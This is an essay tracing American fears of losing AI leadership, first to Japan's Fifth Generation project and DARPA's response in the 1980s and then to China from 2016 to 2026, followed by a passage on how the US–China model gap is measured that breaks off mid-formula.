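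grandparent(X, Z) :- parent(X, Y), parent(Y, Z).
```

In the first two lines, Aiko is a parent of Ben, and Ben is a parent of Chie. The third line is a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. The programmer does not tell the computer how to search for an answer. If a user asks who Chie's grandparent is, the computer tries Aiko and Ben in the first condition, checks that Ben is a parent of Chie, and answers "Aiko".

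A program that gives medical advice might need thousands of rules, and an ordinary processor would have to try them one after another. ICOT bet that many processors could try them at once, that hardware designed for logic would do this better than ordinary computers, and that people could write down enough of what experts know for the answers to be useful.

The project looked reasonable in 1982. Expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, were starting to produce results that companies would pay for. Chips were getting cheaper and faster, and American AI researchers also wanted computers built for their own preferred language, LISP.

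Prolog proved poorly suited to parallel machines because it tries alternatives in order and backs up when one fails, so ICOT designed a new language. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) explains that languages of this type put a test, called a guard, on each rule and run only the first rule whose guard succeeds. This made it easier to divide the work among processors but removed Prolog's automatic search through the alternatives. If the family records listed several grandparents for Chie, Prolog could find each in turn, but a programmer using the new language would have to write that search.

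### "The wimpish end of the American century"

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist, and Pamela McCorduck, a science writer, did the most to alarm Americans about the project. Their 1983 book, *The Fifth Generation*, predicted that computers which process knowledge would dominate the industry by the 1990s and that the United States would fall behind unless it organised its own effort. Without one, they warned, the country faced the "wimpish end" of the American century and a future as an agrarian nation.

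Feigenbaum knew the technology and the Japanese researchers well. He had also co-founded two companies that sold AI software, and his field would benefit from the remedy he proposed.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), attacked the book in The New York Review of Books that October. He expected Japan to build some remarkable hardware but "nothing radically in advance of American designs". He pointed out that two leading American researchers had written in 1958 that machines could already think, learn and create, and would soon handle the whole range of human problems. He also thought the book's only real argument for a national programme was military, and quoted a Pentagon official who had told Feigenbaum and McCorduck that he would fund an American Fifth Generation if they could think of a good defence application. In an exchange of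 letters with Weizenbaum that December, they joked that he couldn't recognise a send-up, but didn't defend their forecast about Japan.

McCarthy thought the project's parallel machines were straightforward engineering and would probably succeed. But he argued that computers could not reason about everyday matters without common sense, and when he asked at ICOT who was working on that, he was told that nobody was. He thought it required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule, and he doubted that engineers on three-year loans from computer companies would make them. McCarthy was not neutral about a project built on Prolog, since he had invented LISP and specialized in common sense, but his forecast proved accurate.

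He also opposed answering Japan with a single government plan like the Apollo moon programme. Apollo's managers could cut everything outside their plan because they knew from the start what they had to build. In AI, he argued, managers might cut the work that turned out to matter. In his notes for the review, he also complained that journalists hold readers' attention by threatening them with death.

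### MCC and the antitrust law

American computer and chip companies responded by forming the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a research consortium in Austin, Texas, led by Admiral Bobby Inman, a former head of the National Security Agency. McCarthy welcomed it because until then the federal government had paid for almost all basic research in computing. MCC worked on chip packaging, computer design and software as well as AI, so it was not simply a copy of the Japanese project.

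Competitors who did research together risked antitrust suits, in which a losing company had to pay three times the damage it had caused. The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984 required courts to weigh the benefits of joint research before finding it illegal. It also limited companies to paying actual damages if they had notified the government of the venture. MCC, which closed in 2000, was already at work when the act passed, but the law made later consortia such as Sematech less risky.

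Britain also reacted to the Japanese project, with the Alvey Programme, which funded research in information technology from 1984 to 1990.

### Strategic Computing

The largest American response was a programme at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which Eisenhower's administration had created as ARPA after Sputnik. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) traces the programme to Robert Kahn, the head of DARPA's computing office. He believed that budget cuts in the 1970s had left talented American researchers without enough money to pursue their ideas.

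Kahn's first proposal justified the spending by competition with Japan, which had overtaken the United States in memory chips and might do the same in AI, "the last bastion of U.S. leadership in the computer field". The version he finished in May 1983 gave the Soviet Union as the main reason instead, although the technology was much the same. A military rationale was natural for DARPA, a military agency, but the ease of the switch suggests that Kahn wanted the research whichever rival justified it. DARPA had told Congress about the programme that April, so Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book may have helped to sell it but probably did not prompt it.

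Kahn's director, Robert Cooper, insisted on promising specific weapons and military systems. Kahn thought it was futile to predict what uncertain research would produce, but Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* credits Cooper's promises with winning over Washington.

DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to surprises themselves. Its published plan, *Strategic Computing* (1983), gives an example from a then-recent conflict, in which aircraft approached a computer-controlled radar in groups of four and then suddenly split up in four directions. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but nobody in the field could make it, and programmers at home took several days to write new software and send it out.

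The plan called for $50 million in fiscal 1984, $95 million in 1985 and $150 million in 1986, and a total of about $600 million over five years. The budget for the first three years was about nine times what Japan's government spent on the first stage of its project. By 1993 DARPA had spent about $1 billion on the program. The table compares the plan's main goals with the results that Roland and Shiman describe.

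| Goal in 1983 | Result |
|---|---|
| A land vehicle that could navigate by itself | DARPA cancelled it, but research continued on Carnegie Mellon University's NavLab vehicles |
| A computer assistant for fighter pilots | DARPA cancelled it after it had produced some useful components |
| A system to help naval commanders manage battles | The Navy received two expert systems that did useful planning and analysis |
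| Speech recognition and language understanding | Met or exceeded the plan's goals |
| Computer vision | One of the two greatest disappointments |
| Expert systems that could work in any field | The other great disappointment, because researchers could not combine the parts into one general system |
| Much faster parallel computers | Researchers built working machines, but they were very hard to program for most uses |

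### How the Japanese project ended

Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan* reprints a June 1992 New York Times report that the project was "fizzling to a close". The project had missed many of its ambitious goals, Japanese computer companies did not want its technology, and MITI was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Kazuhiro Fuchi, the project's head, said people had once criticised him for being reckless and now criticised him for failing.

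Whether the Fifth Generation project failed depends on which goals it is judged against. Furukawa's figures imply that each processor in ICOT's last machines could make about 200,000 inferences a second, so a thousand of them working perfectly together would have made 200 million, near the bottom of the range in the original plan. Wolfgang Bibel, a German computer scientist, complained that the public had mistaken the project's long-term vision for its final targets. In his *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* (1992), he called the project an outstanding success but wrote that its economic impact so far was "probably close to zero".

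Most of the favourable evaluations came from people who shared ICOT's faith in logic programming. Bibel had been in touch with its leaders since 1979. Ehud Shapiro, whose own programming language had influenced ICOT's, attended the evaluation workshop. Shapiro (1992) joked that it resembled psychological warfare by the "Logic Programming Mafia" against the two MITI officials present. He agreed that ICOT had reached its technical goals, but concluded that it had shown only that its approach was practical, not that it was superior. His verdict is probably the most reliable, because a sympathetic participant had little reason to understate the results.

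The project's clearest failure was its bet on special hardware. Makers of ordinary microprocessors sold so many that they could afford to improve them constantly, while ICOT had to design new machines for a handful of users. ICOT's software ran properly only on those machines, so few people elsewhere could try it. *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* (2009) says Japanese companies refused to turn the hardware into products. MITI then paid for two more years of work, largely to move the software to ordinary computers. DARPA had made a similar mistake when it bought LISP machines for its researchers just as the field was moving to general-purpose workstations, but it changed course sooner.

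Faster inference also did not supply missing knowledge. The three-line program above can identify a grandparent, but it cannot infer that Aiko must be older than Chie until someone adds a rule about ages. People rely on an enormous number of such facts without noticing, and someone has to write each one down and keep it consistent with the rest. An official who helped plan the project acknowledged in 1993 that Japanese companies were trying out expert systems but lacked established methods for developing them.

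The plan made these problems harder to correct. *Evaluation of the FGCS Project* argues that MITI ran basic research under a framework meant for industrial development, with phases, milestones and hardware settled in advance. The New York Times likewise wrote that Japan's ability to stick to a long-term plan, which Americans had envied, had become a weakness once the industry changed direction.

The project gave Japan researchers who knew parallel computing and had contacts abroad. *Report on FGCS Project* predicted that Japanese manufacturers would draw heavily on those skills when they needed parallel systems, even though the manufacturers had given the project weak support.

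### Was the American money wasted?

The American programmes were largely unnecessary as a defence against Japan. Roland and Shiman report that the American lead in AI and software engineering grew during the decade. But even some supporters of Strategic Computing thought the Japanese were already heading in the wrong direction before the United States responded, so the growing lead does not show that the programme worked.

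The programme did much better as research. Roland and Shiman think DARPA probably spent the money as effectively as any government research programme, and more effectively than most. The programme helped to develop parallel computers and speech recognition, and a service called MOSIS let university researchers have their own chip designs made and tested. They also mention a claim that planning software that helped to organise military transport in the 1991 Gulf War was valuable enough to justify everything the programme had spent on AI. That is hard to check, since the United States would presumably have won without the software. DARPA commissioned their history but later withdrew its funding, so their praise is not just a sponsor's publicity.

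They mainly criticize Strategic Computing for never connecting its parts into the intelligent machines it had promised. They blame erratic management, including frequent changes of leadership, but doubt that any plan could have connected components that nobody had invented yet. *ARPA and SCI*, a review of their book, suggests that many of the goals were premature. The lack of necessary technology is a more convincing explanation than poor management, because Japan's project had a much steadier plan and ran into the same difficulty with knowledge.

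Neither country spent much of its money on the approach behind today's AI, in which networks of simple units learn from large amounts of data. Research on such networks influenced Strategic Computing in the late 1980s but lost prominence before the programme ended. Feigenbaum and McCorduck were right that AI would matter a great deal, but wrong about which country would soon take the lead and which methods it would use.

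By the early 1990s DARPA had moved its computer research from machine intelligence to high-performance computing, where its results were better. It kept spending under the Strategic Computing budget heading, though the programme now drew little attention. Congress's auditors noticed the change in 1993, but Congress never demanded an explanation of what had happened to the original goal.

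## Claims that the United States is losing to China in AI, 2016–2026

After the Fifth Generation project ended, few Americans worried that another country would overtake theirs in AI. The worry came back in 2017, about China instead of Japan. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. In July 2017 China's government published a national AI plan, and some Americans began to compare the two events with Sputnik.

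### AlphaGo and China's plan

In *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2017), Allen argued that AlphaGo's match was a Sputnik moment for China rather than for the United States. Americans had learned from Sputnik that rockets mattered and that their country was behind. The Chinese learned the same about AI from AlphaGo's match, in a game their country has played for thousands of years.

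Allen thought China was still behind overall, though not far. He was alarmed because he thought it would probably become dominant unless American policy changed massively. He had some real evidence of China's current strength, such as Chinese programmers' wins in machine-learning competitions and a speech-recognition system from the Chinese company Baidu that beat Western firms by a year. His forecast relied mostly on the plan and its funding, whose total Beijing had not announced. He also wrote that China meant to lead the world in AI by 2025, but the plan set that goal for 2030 and aimed to lead only in some technologies by 2025.

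Eric Schmidt, the chairman of Google's parent company, had made a bolder forecast a month earlier. He told an audience of security officials and researchers that China would catch up by 2020, be ahead by 2025 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. Few people who warn of a gap give dates that anyone can check. Schmidt's first two dates have passed, and American companies still make the strongest public models.

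Both men wanted more public money for research, when the Trump administration was proposing to cut the National Science Foundation's AI budget by 10 per cent. Democrats soon gave similar warnings about China. In their first presidential debate of 2019, Pete Buttigieg said that China could soon "run circles around us in artificial intelligence". That summer, Politico asked whether America was ceding the future of AI. It quoted Elsa Kania, a researcher on the Chinese military, who pointed out that the city of Tianjin alone planned to spend $16 billion on AI, while the whole American government was spending several billion.

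The Intercept mocked these warnings in July 2019 because nobody would say what the United States would win. Tianjin was using AI to watch its residents, and The Intercept wrote that in a race to do that, "Second place sounds more than fine." The article raised a good question about why a lead matters, but it didn't address Kania's figure. That figure was weak for a different reason: it compared what a Chinese city said it would spend with what Washington was actually spending. Later that year, Ashwin Acharya and Zachary Arnold of Georgetown University estimated that China's government had spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018, not the tens of billions that Americans often assumed.

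### A commission, a resignation and a "Manhattan Project"

Congress had meanwhile created a National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Schmidt. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission concluded that China had the power, talent and ambition to become the world leader in AI within a decade if trends did not change, and that the United States was not prepared to compete. It asked Congress to double non-military spending on AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep the country at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking.

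The government never spent close to $32 billion, but its chip policy went further than the commission had asked. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that a lead of a couple of generations was no longer enough and that the country needed as large a lead as possible. The next month, the administration restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

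Nicolas Chaillan went much further than the commission. In October 2021, a month after resigning as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, he told the Financial Times that the United States had no fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years and that it was "already a done deal". He blamed slow bureaucracy, long debates about AI ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. He was an excellent witness on the Pentagon, but nearly all his evidence was about the American side, so it could not show that China was doing better.

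Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who had led the Pentagon's first large AI project and then its AI centre, knew the same bureaucracy but disagreed. In *Written Testimony of Lieutenant General John (Jack) N.T. Shanahan (USAF, Ret.)* (2023), prepared for a Senate forum, he "firmly" dismissed the idea that the race was lost, because China's armed forces were having much the same trouble getting AI into wide use. He still wanted substantially more money, bigger bets and faster adoption, and said the country must not slow down.

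Shanahan also warned that leaders in each country, relying on exaggerated claims and poor information, were convinced the other was rapidly building military AI, and that both countries might rush out untested systems as a result. The bomber and missile gaps also grew out of fear and limited intelligence. Shanahan's first recommendation was that the intelligence agencies continuously update a comparison of the United States, China and Russia, covering money and military organisation as well as technology.

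By then the argument had reached civilian AI. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in late 2022, and opponents of regulating such systems said that new rules would hand the lead to China. Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding answered them in Foreign Affairs in June 2023. They thought Chinese language models were two or three years behind, depended heavily on research published abroad, and were held back by a chip shortage and strict censorship. They concluded that the United States could regulate AI without losing its lead. Their estimate was reasonable for 2023, but their conclusion depended on the gap lasting, and it shrank faster than they had suggested.

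In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan body that advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" the top recommendation in its annual report. The goal was to be first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. The government would give AI, cloud and data-centre companies long-term contracts and priority for supplies. The original Manhattan Project began out of fear of a German atomic bomb project, but the commission offered little evidence that China's government had a crash programme to build AGI.

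Schmidt was among those who objected. In a March 2025 paper with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, he argued that China would respond to such a project, possibly by sabotaging it. He still considered China a serious rival, as the commission did, but they disagreed about what would happen if the United States acted on that belief.

### DeepSeek, January 2025

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before it answers. It scored close to OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on tests of mathematics and coding. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens (fragments of words) of output, while OpenAI charged $60. DeepSeek also published R1's weights, so other companies could run the model themselves.

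The most widely repeated claim about DeepSeek was that it had matched the best American AI for less than $6 million. The number came from its paper on V3, the model on which it had built R1. V3's final training took about 2.79 million hours of processor time, which comes to about $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said in the paper that this excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded the cost of owning the chips, paying the staff and turning V3 into R1, so it was not comparable to an American company's annual spending.

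Investors also inferred that cheaper training would reduce demand for chips. On 27 January Nvidia's shares fell by 17 per cent, taking almost $600 billion off its value, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. But people may use more of something when it gets cheaper. Within months Nvidia was worth more than before the fall, so investors had misjudged its future sales when they panicked.

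The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment", and President Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry. OpenAI had told officials that it was four to six months ahead of its competitors, as one of its speakers recalled in a talk reported by The Washington Times (2025), and DeepSeek appeared five months later. The estimate was about right, but OpenAI had not expected the first company to catch up to be Chinese.

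People drew opposite lessons from R1 about chip export controls. Some said it proved that the controls had failed, or had even led Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, OpenAI's main American rival, replied that costs had been falling quickly everywhere and that DeepSeek was roughly on the trend. He thought the controls mattered more than before because the next generation of models would need far more chips. R1 alone could not settle the disagreement, because some of DeepSeek's chips dated from before the controls had tightened and outsiders did not know how many chips it had.

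### Cruz, Cantwell and the state laws

The Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing called "Winning the AI Race" on 8 May 2025. Ted Cruz, its Republican chairman, said that the way to beat China was to out-innovate it rather than burden developers with European-style rules, and promised a bill to let companies test AI with fewer restrictions. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat, also wanted the United States to win, but the year before she had sponsored a bill to have a federal institute develop technical standards for AI, which Cruz regarded as a step towards regulation. The witnesses came from OpenAI, Microsoft, the chip maker AMD and the data-centre company CoreWeave, all of which would gain from more spending on computing.

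Two weeks later the House passed a budget bill that would have banned states from regulating AI for ten years. Supporters warned that the country would lose to China without the ban (Abiri, 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, on an amendment that Cantwell supported. Nearly every senator would have said that America had to stay ahead of China, so that belief evidently had little effect on the vote.

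Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls the argument behind the ban the "Regulation Sacrifice". He traces it through a February 2025 speech in Paris, in which Vice President Vance warned that too much regulation could kill the industry, and through companies' submissions to the White House the next month. In its submission, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030" and asked for relief from state laws and for the right to train on copyrighted work.

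He himself argues that giving up safety rules for speed makes sense only if the rules really slow companies down, the speed produces a lasting lead, and being first makes a country safer. He thinks all three assumptions are false. He calls the last one perhaps the most dangerous, because weaker rules would also help adversaries spread disinformation and put biological weapons within more people's reach. He points out that the gap between American and Chinese models had narrowed within about a year, and argues that a country should not accept permanent risks for an advantage that lasts months.

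Opponents of regulation can use the same fact. If the United States leads by only a few months, a rule that delays American companies by that long could erase the lead, whereas a country three years ahead has time to be careful. In 2023, Toner and her colleagues applied the same reasoning to a larger lead and reached the opposite conclusion. A small lead therefore doesn't settle whether to regulate. The dispute is about how much a lead of a few months is worth, and neither side has much evidence on that.

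### Kimi K3, July 2026

Several Chinese releases revived comparisons with DeepSeek. In November 2025 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up founded in 2023, released Kimi K2 Thinking, which beat leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic on some measures. The Star's *Why new model of China's Moonshot AI stirs 'DeepSeek moment' debate* (2025) described a new debate about American supremacy. Moonshot's next big model, Kimi K3, drew a much stronger reaction on 16 July 2026.

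Within a day, K3 had taken first place in Arena's test of front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the best American models on sale. In the test, people compare models' work without knowing which model made it. Moonshot also claimed that K3 had substantially outperformed Sol in general. Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, reports that the independent firm Artificial Analysis ranked K3 behind both Sol and Fable 5, but ahead of the models the two American companies had been selling shortly before.

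*Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Moonshot charged $15 for a million tokens of K3's output, compared with $50 for Fable 5. K3 was thus 70 per cent cheaper than Fable 5, but about 17 times as expensive as DeepSeek's latest model, which cost 87 cents. Cheap Chinese AI already existed by July 2026, but K3 was the first Chinese model close enough to the top that its maker could charge a good deal for it. It was also the largest model whose weights any company had promised to publish. Moonshot planned to release them on 27 July.

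Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) inferred from this that the commanding American lead was gone. The headline overstated the article, which explained that K3 had caught up with models that had been the most advanced weeks earlier, and that OpenAI and Anthropic were already building better ones. The headline of Washington Examiner's *China blows past America on AI* (2026) also overstated its text, which claimed only that China was closing the gap quickly.

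In a report called "China has caught up in frontier AI", Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated that China's usual lag of six to eight months had shrunk to "a matter of weeks". Most informed people had not expected this a few days earlier. According to Gordon, Amodei thought a Chinese laboratory would need another six months to get this close, and Elon Musk had suggested early 2027. They had underestimated Moonshot, and forecasts like theirs are hard to reconcile with the view that the alarm over China is merely threat inflation.

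Others thought the evidence did not yet justify the excitement. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned on the first day that early scores and viral demonstrations might overstate K3's performance on ordinary work. In MarketWatch's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*, the analyst Max Weinbach called K3 a good model but preferred a cheaper one from OpenAI, which he found more reliable about facts. Compare the Cloud's *Kimi K3's benchmark results spark 'AI Sputnik moment' warnings among technology influencers* (2026) found that prominent people on social media were more worried about American leadership than curious about what the model could do.

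Shares fell, though less than in 2025. Nvidia lost 1.2 per cent on the day after the release. The Taiwanese chip maker TSMC lost 7 per cent and SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, lost 9 per cent, but a sell-off in chip shares had already begun. The largest fall that Gordon lists was almost 30 per cent, at Z.ai, a Chinese company that makes a competing open-weight model. Its shareholders evidently saw K3 as one company beating another, which talk of a race between two countries can obscure.

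### The accusation against Moonshot

On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, offered a different explanation of K3. He said in a post that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips and had used others in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models" (Stan, 2026, *White House*). The United States bars the sale of these chips to Chinese companies. Kratsios also accused Moonshot of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually a stronger one. According to Chow (2026), in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, the allegedly distilled model was Fable 5.

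Moonshot denied using American models to train K3, Egypt Independent reported. A week later, *Panic over Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for 'open' AI* (2026) noted that neither Moonshot nor Nvidia had publicly responded about the chips. Beijing called the accusations baseless and American threats of sanctions "technological bullying", according to DW. Li (2026) writes in *Kimi K3 under fire, part 2* that Chinese officials and state-backed media presented the affair as part of an effort to contain Chinese open-weight AI.

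Kratsios published no evidence with his post, but the claim about chips is plausible because smugglers had been getting restricted Nvidia chips into China for years. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) adds that buying them would have meant getting around Chinese import controls as well as American export controls, since Beijing wants its companies to use domestic chips. Buying the servers also differs from renting time on servers abroad, as Chinese companies had been doing, because the export rules had been written mainly to stop chips from reaching China.

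Distillation from Fable 5 can explain only part of K3's performance. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, so Moonshot had at most about six weeks to use it, and a model of K3's size would have been well into training by then. Anthropic had also accused Moonshot and two other Chinese companies of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, but that was before Fable 5 came out. Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and had good reason to welcome the accusation, told Axios in *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* that he did not think distillation could explain away K3's performance. Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another Washington think tank, gave most of the credit to Moonshot's talent and resources.

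If Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips, as it is accused of doing, the model is weaker evidence that China can do without them and better evidence that chips are getting past the export controls. K3 would still be a strong model that anyone could download.

### One model, many remedies

David Sacks, an investor who advises the White House on technology, responded to Kimi K3 the day after its release by writing, "This is how you lose the AI race," according to Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026). He blamed local bans on data centres and a push to have federal agencies approve models before release. Five weeks earlier, Anthropic had proposed a law that would let the government block models that failed independent safety tests.

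K3 is weak evidence for Sacks's remedy, because the approval process was still a proposal and can't have slowed the American models that K3 was catching up with. Sacks may still be right that such a process would slow later models, but that argument doesn't depend on Moonshot's release of K3.

The Next Web reported that the investor Vinod Khosla blamed immigration policy and that Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, wanted Congress to investigate. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reports that some officials and members of Congress considered banning or limiting Chinese open-weight models. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wanted Americans to embrace them instead. The commentary on a Sputnik moment for open AI also opposed a ban, because the rest of the world would keep using the models while American researchers lost access to them. It expressed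 hope that the scare would push American companies to publish more models of their own.

The disagreement is clearest in chip policy, where the same administration has acted on both sides. In April 2025 it blocked sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls, and in July it reversed the decision. The argument for blocking sales is that China is close behind and held back by a lack of chips. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology so that they would not build a rival to it. Also in July, the White House's own AI plan called for denying adversaries advanced computing.

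Both sides accept that China is close behind, but they disagree about how soon Chinese companies could replace Nvidia. The release of K3 did not resolve that question either. LongCat 2.0, another Chinese model released that summer, may be more relevant, because the food-delivery company Meituan announced that it had trained the model entirely on Chinese chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by Gordon, thought this would have been inconceivable when the export controls began in 2022.

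### Who gains from the claims

Almost everyone who has argued that the United States is or is not losing in AI has had something to gain. Schmidt invested in AI companies while he led the commission that asked for more AI spending. Palmer Luckey, who in 2019 wanted an American AI programme modelled on the nuclear arms race, runs a company that sells AI to the military. Nvidia makes money from selling chips to China and from companies that run Chinese models on its hardware. Anthropic and OpenAI compete directly with the models that some officials want to ban. On the day K3 was released, Axios quoted an observer who thought the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI would not lobby against open-weight models unless they were worried.

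Their customers have the opposite interest. The American delivery company DoorDash was moving simpler work to Kimi to save money, and the coding company Cursor had built one of its products on an earlier Kimi model. This may be why much of Silicon Valley opposed restrictions. The chip industry split the same way in 1985, when IBM and other buyers of Japanese memory would not support limits on imports.

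Some of the money now goes directly into elections. Before the Texas primary of March 2026, an advertisement for the Republican congressional candidate Chris Gober praised his support for technology investment to "defeat China" but never mentioned AI. The Texas Tribune (2026) traced it to Leading the Future, a network of political committees whose backers include Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) reported that an offshoot, Build American AI, planned to spend millions on advertisements for federal rather than state regulation. Industry would clearly prefer one set of rules, and probably light ones, to fifty, and competition with China is a more appealing reason to give voters.

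Officials can also gain from playing a rival down. By June 2026 a panel of government agencies had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies to a trade blacklist. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration delayed the move to avoid friction with Beijing. The delay shows only that officials had other things to bargain for, not that they thought DeepSeek was harmless.

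### The officials who say America leads

Lutnick has been the most consistent in arguing that the United States is winning. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests AI models, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* announced the results. Lutnick summarized them by saying that "American AI dominates" and added that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. He used the claim that the United States was ahead to support buying American, much the same advice that accompanied claims that it was falling behind.

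Lutnick did the same after K3. On 23 July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found K3 significantly below the best American models at hacking tasks. Lutnick said this showed that the United States still led in frontier AI as a whole. The test was preliminary and covered only cyber skills, so he overstated a real result, just as those who declared the American lead erased had overstated a score in front-end coding. Within a week, one of the president's advisers had said that the country was in danger of losing, his science director that China was cheating, and his commerce secretary that America was ahead. These statements can all be true, but they support different policies.

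Estimates of how long the lead was also diverged. In April CAISI had put DeepSeek's newest model about eight months behind. In July, Chow (2026) wrote in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* that the lead had seemingly shrunk from months to weeks. Three weeks later Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, used a figure of three to six months in a letter to the Commerce Department. Khanna (2026) wanted more government testing and complained that CAISI no longer published its findings on whether Chinese models spread propaganda.

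Calls for American open-weight models continued into November, when Garbarino and Moolenaar, the two Republican committee chairmen, asked Trump for public computing power so that American companies could give away models of their own.

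## What measurements of the US–China AI gap show, 2023–2026

In April 2026 US government testers estimated that China's best AI model was about eight months behind America's. In March, Stanford University had put the best American model's lead at only 2.7 per cent. Both figures can be right, because the first measures how long ago American models were as good and the second compares scores on one popularity test. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, so outsiders can run any test they like on them, which nobody could do with Soviet missiles. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which tests to use and how to turn the results into a gap.

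The longest record comes from Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Every model to top that scale since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI also compares open-weight models with closed ones, regardless of country, and finds that open-weight models have lagged by an average of four months since January 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, according to The Decoder. CAISI (2026), the American testing body, based its figure of eight months on an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro.

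Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research group, expresses the gap as a percentage. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports its estimate for June. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, reports a later estimate of about 3 per cent, along with Stanford's figure.

| Who measured | When | What they compared | Gap |
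|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models on the ECI | 7 months on average, range 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models on the ECI | 4 months on average |
| Stanford AI Index | March 2026 | Best Chinese and American models on Arena | 2.7% |
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and earlier American models | About 8 months |
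| DeepSeek's own results | April 2026 | The same model, on benchmarks DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | 6% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | After September 2026 | Leading Chinese and American models | About 3% |

### Why the percentages mislead

Arena scores models from people's votes in blind comparisons, using a scale like that of chess ratings, on which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese one 1,464. That 39-point lead means odds of 10^(39/400), or about 1.25 to one, so people would prefer the American model's answer in about 56 per cent of comparisons.

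Stanford's 2.7 per cent is the 39-point gap between the models' Arena scores divided by the lower score, 1,464. That percentage means very little, because the scale's starting point is arbitrary and only the differences between scores matter. If Arena took 1,000 points off every score, the models would have 503 and 464 and the gap would be 8.4 per cent, but people would still prefer the American model 56 per cent of the time.

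Winning 56 per cent of comparisons is a small lead, so Stanford had some reason to write that the gap had "effectively closed". But both models can handle many of the requests people bring to such a site, and voters then choose by style, so the votes are a poor guide to which model can do difficult tasks.

Bloomberg Intelligence seems to rely on LiveBench, which scores models out of 100 on questions with checkable answers, so its percentages don't have the same problem. The gap it reports averaged 10 to 15 per cent over the year before June 2026, was 9 per cent in May and 6 per cent in June, and fell to about 3 per cent after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. But because scores can't exceed 100, the gap has to shrink as the leader gets close to that limit, even if the leader is still improving just as quickly at harder tasks.

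### How CAISI gets from answers to months

CAISI adapts a method that examiners use for students, called item response theory. Each model has an ability, θ, and each task has a difficulty, δ. CAISI estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures, using the formula

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

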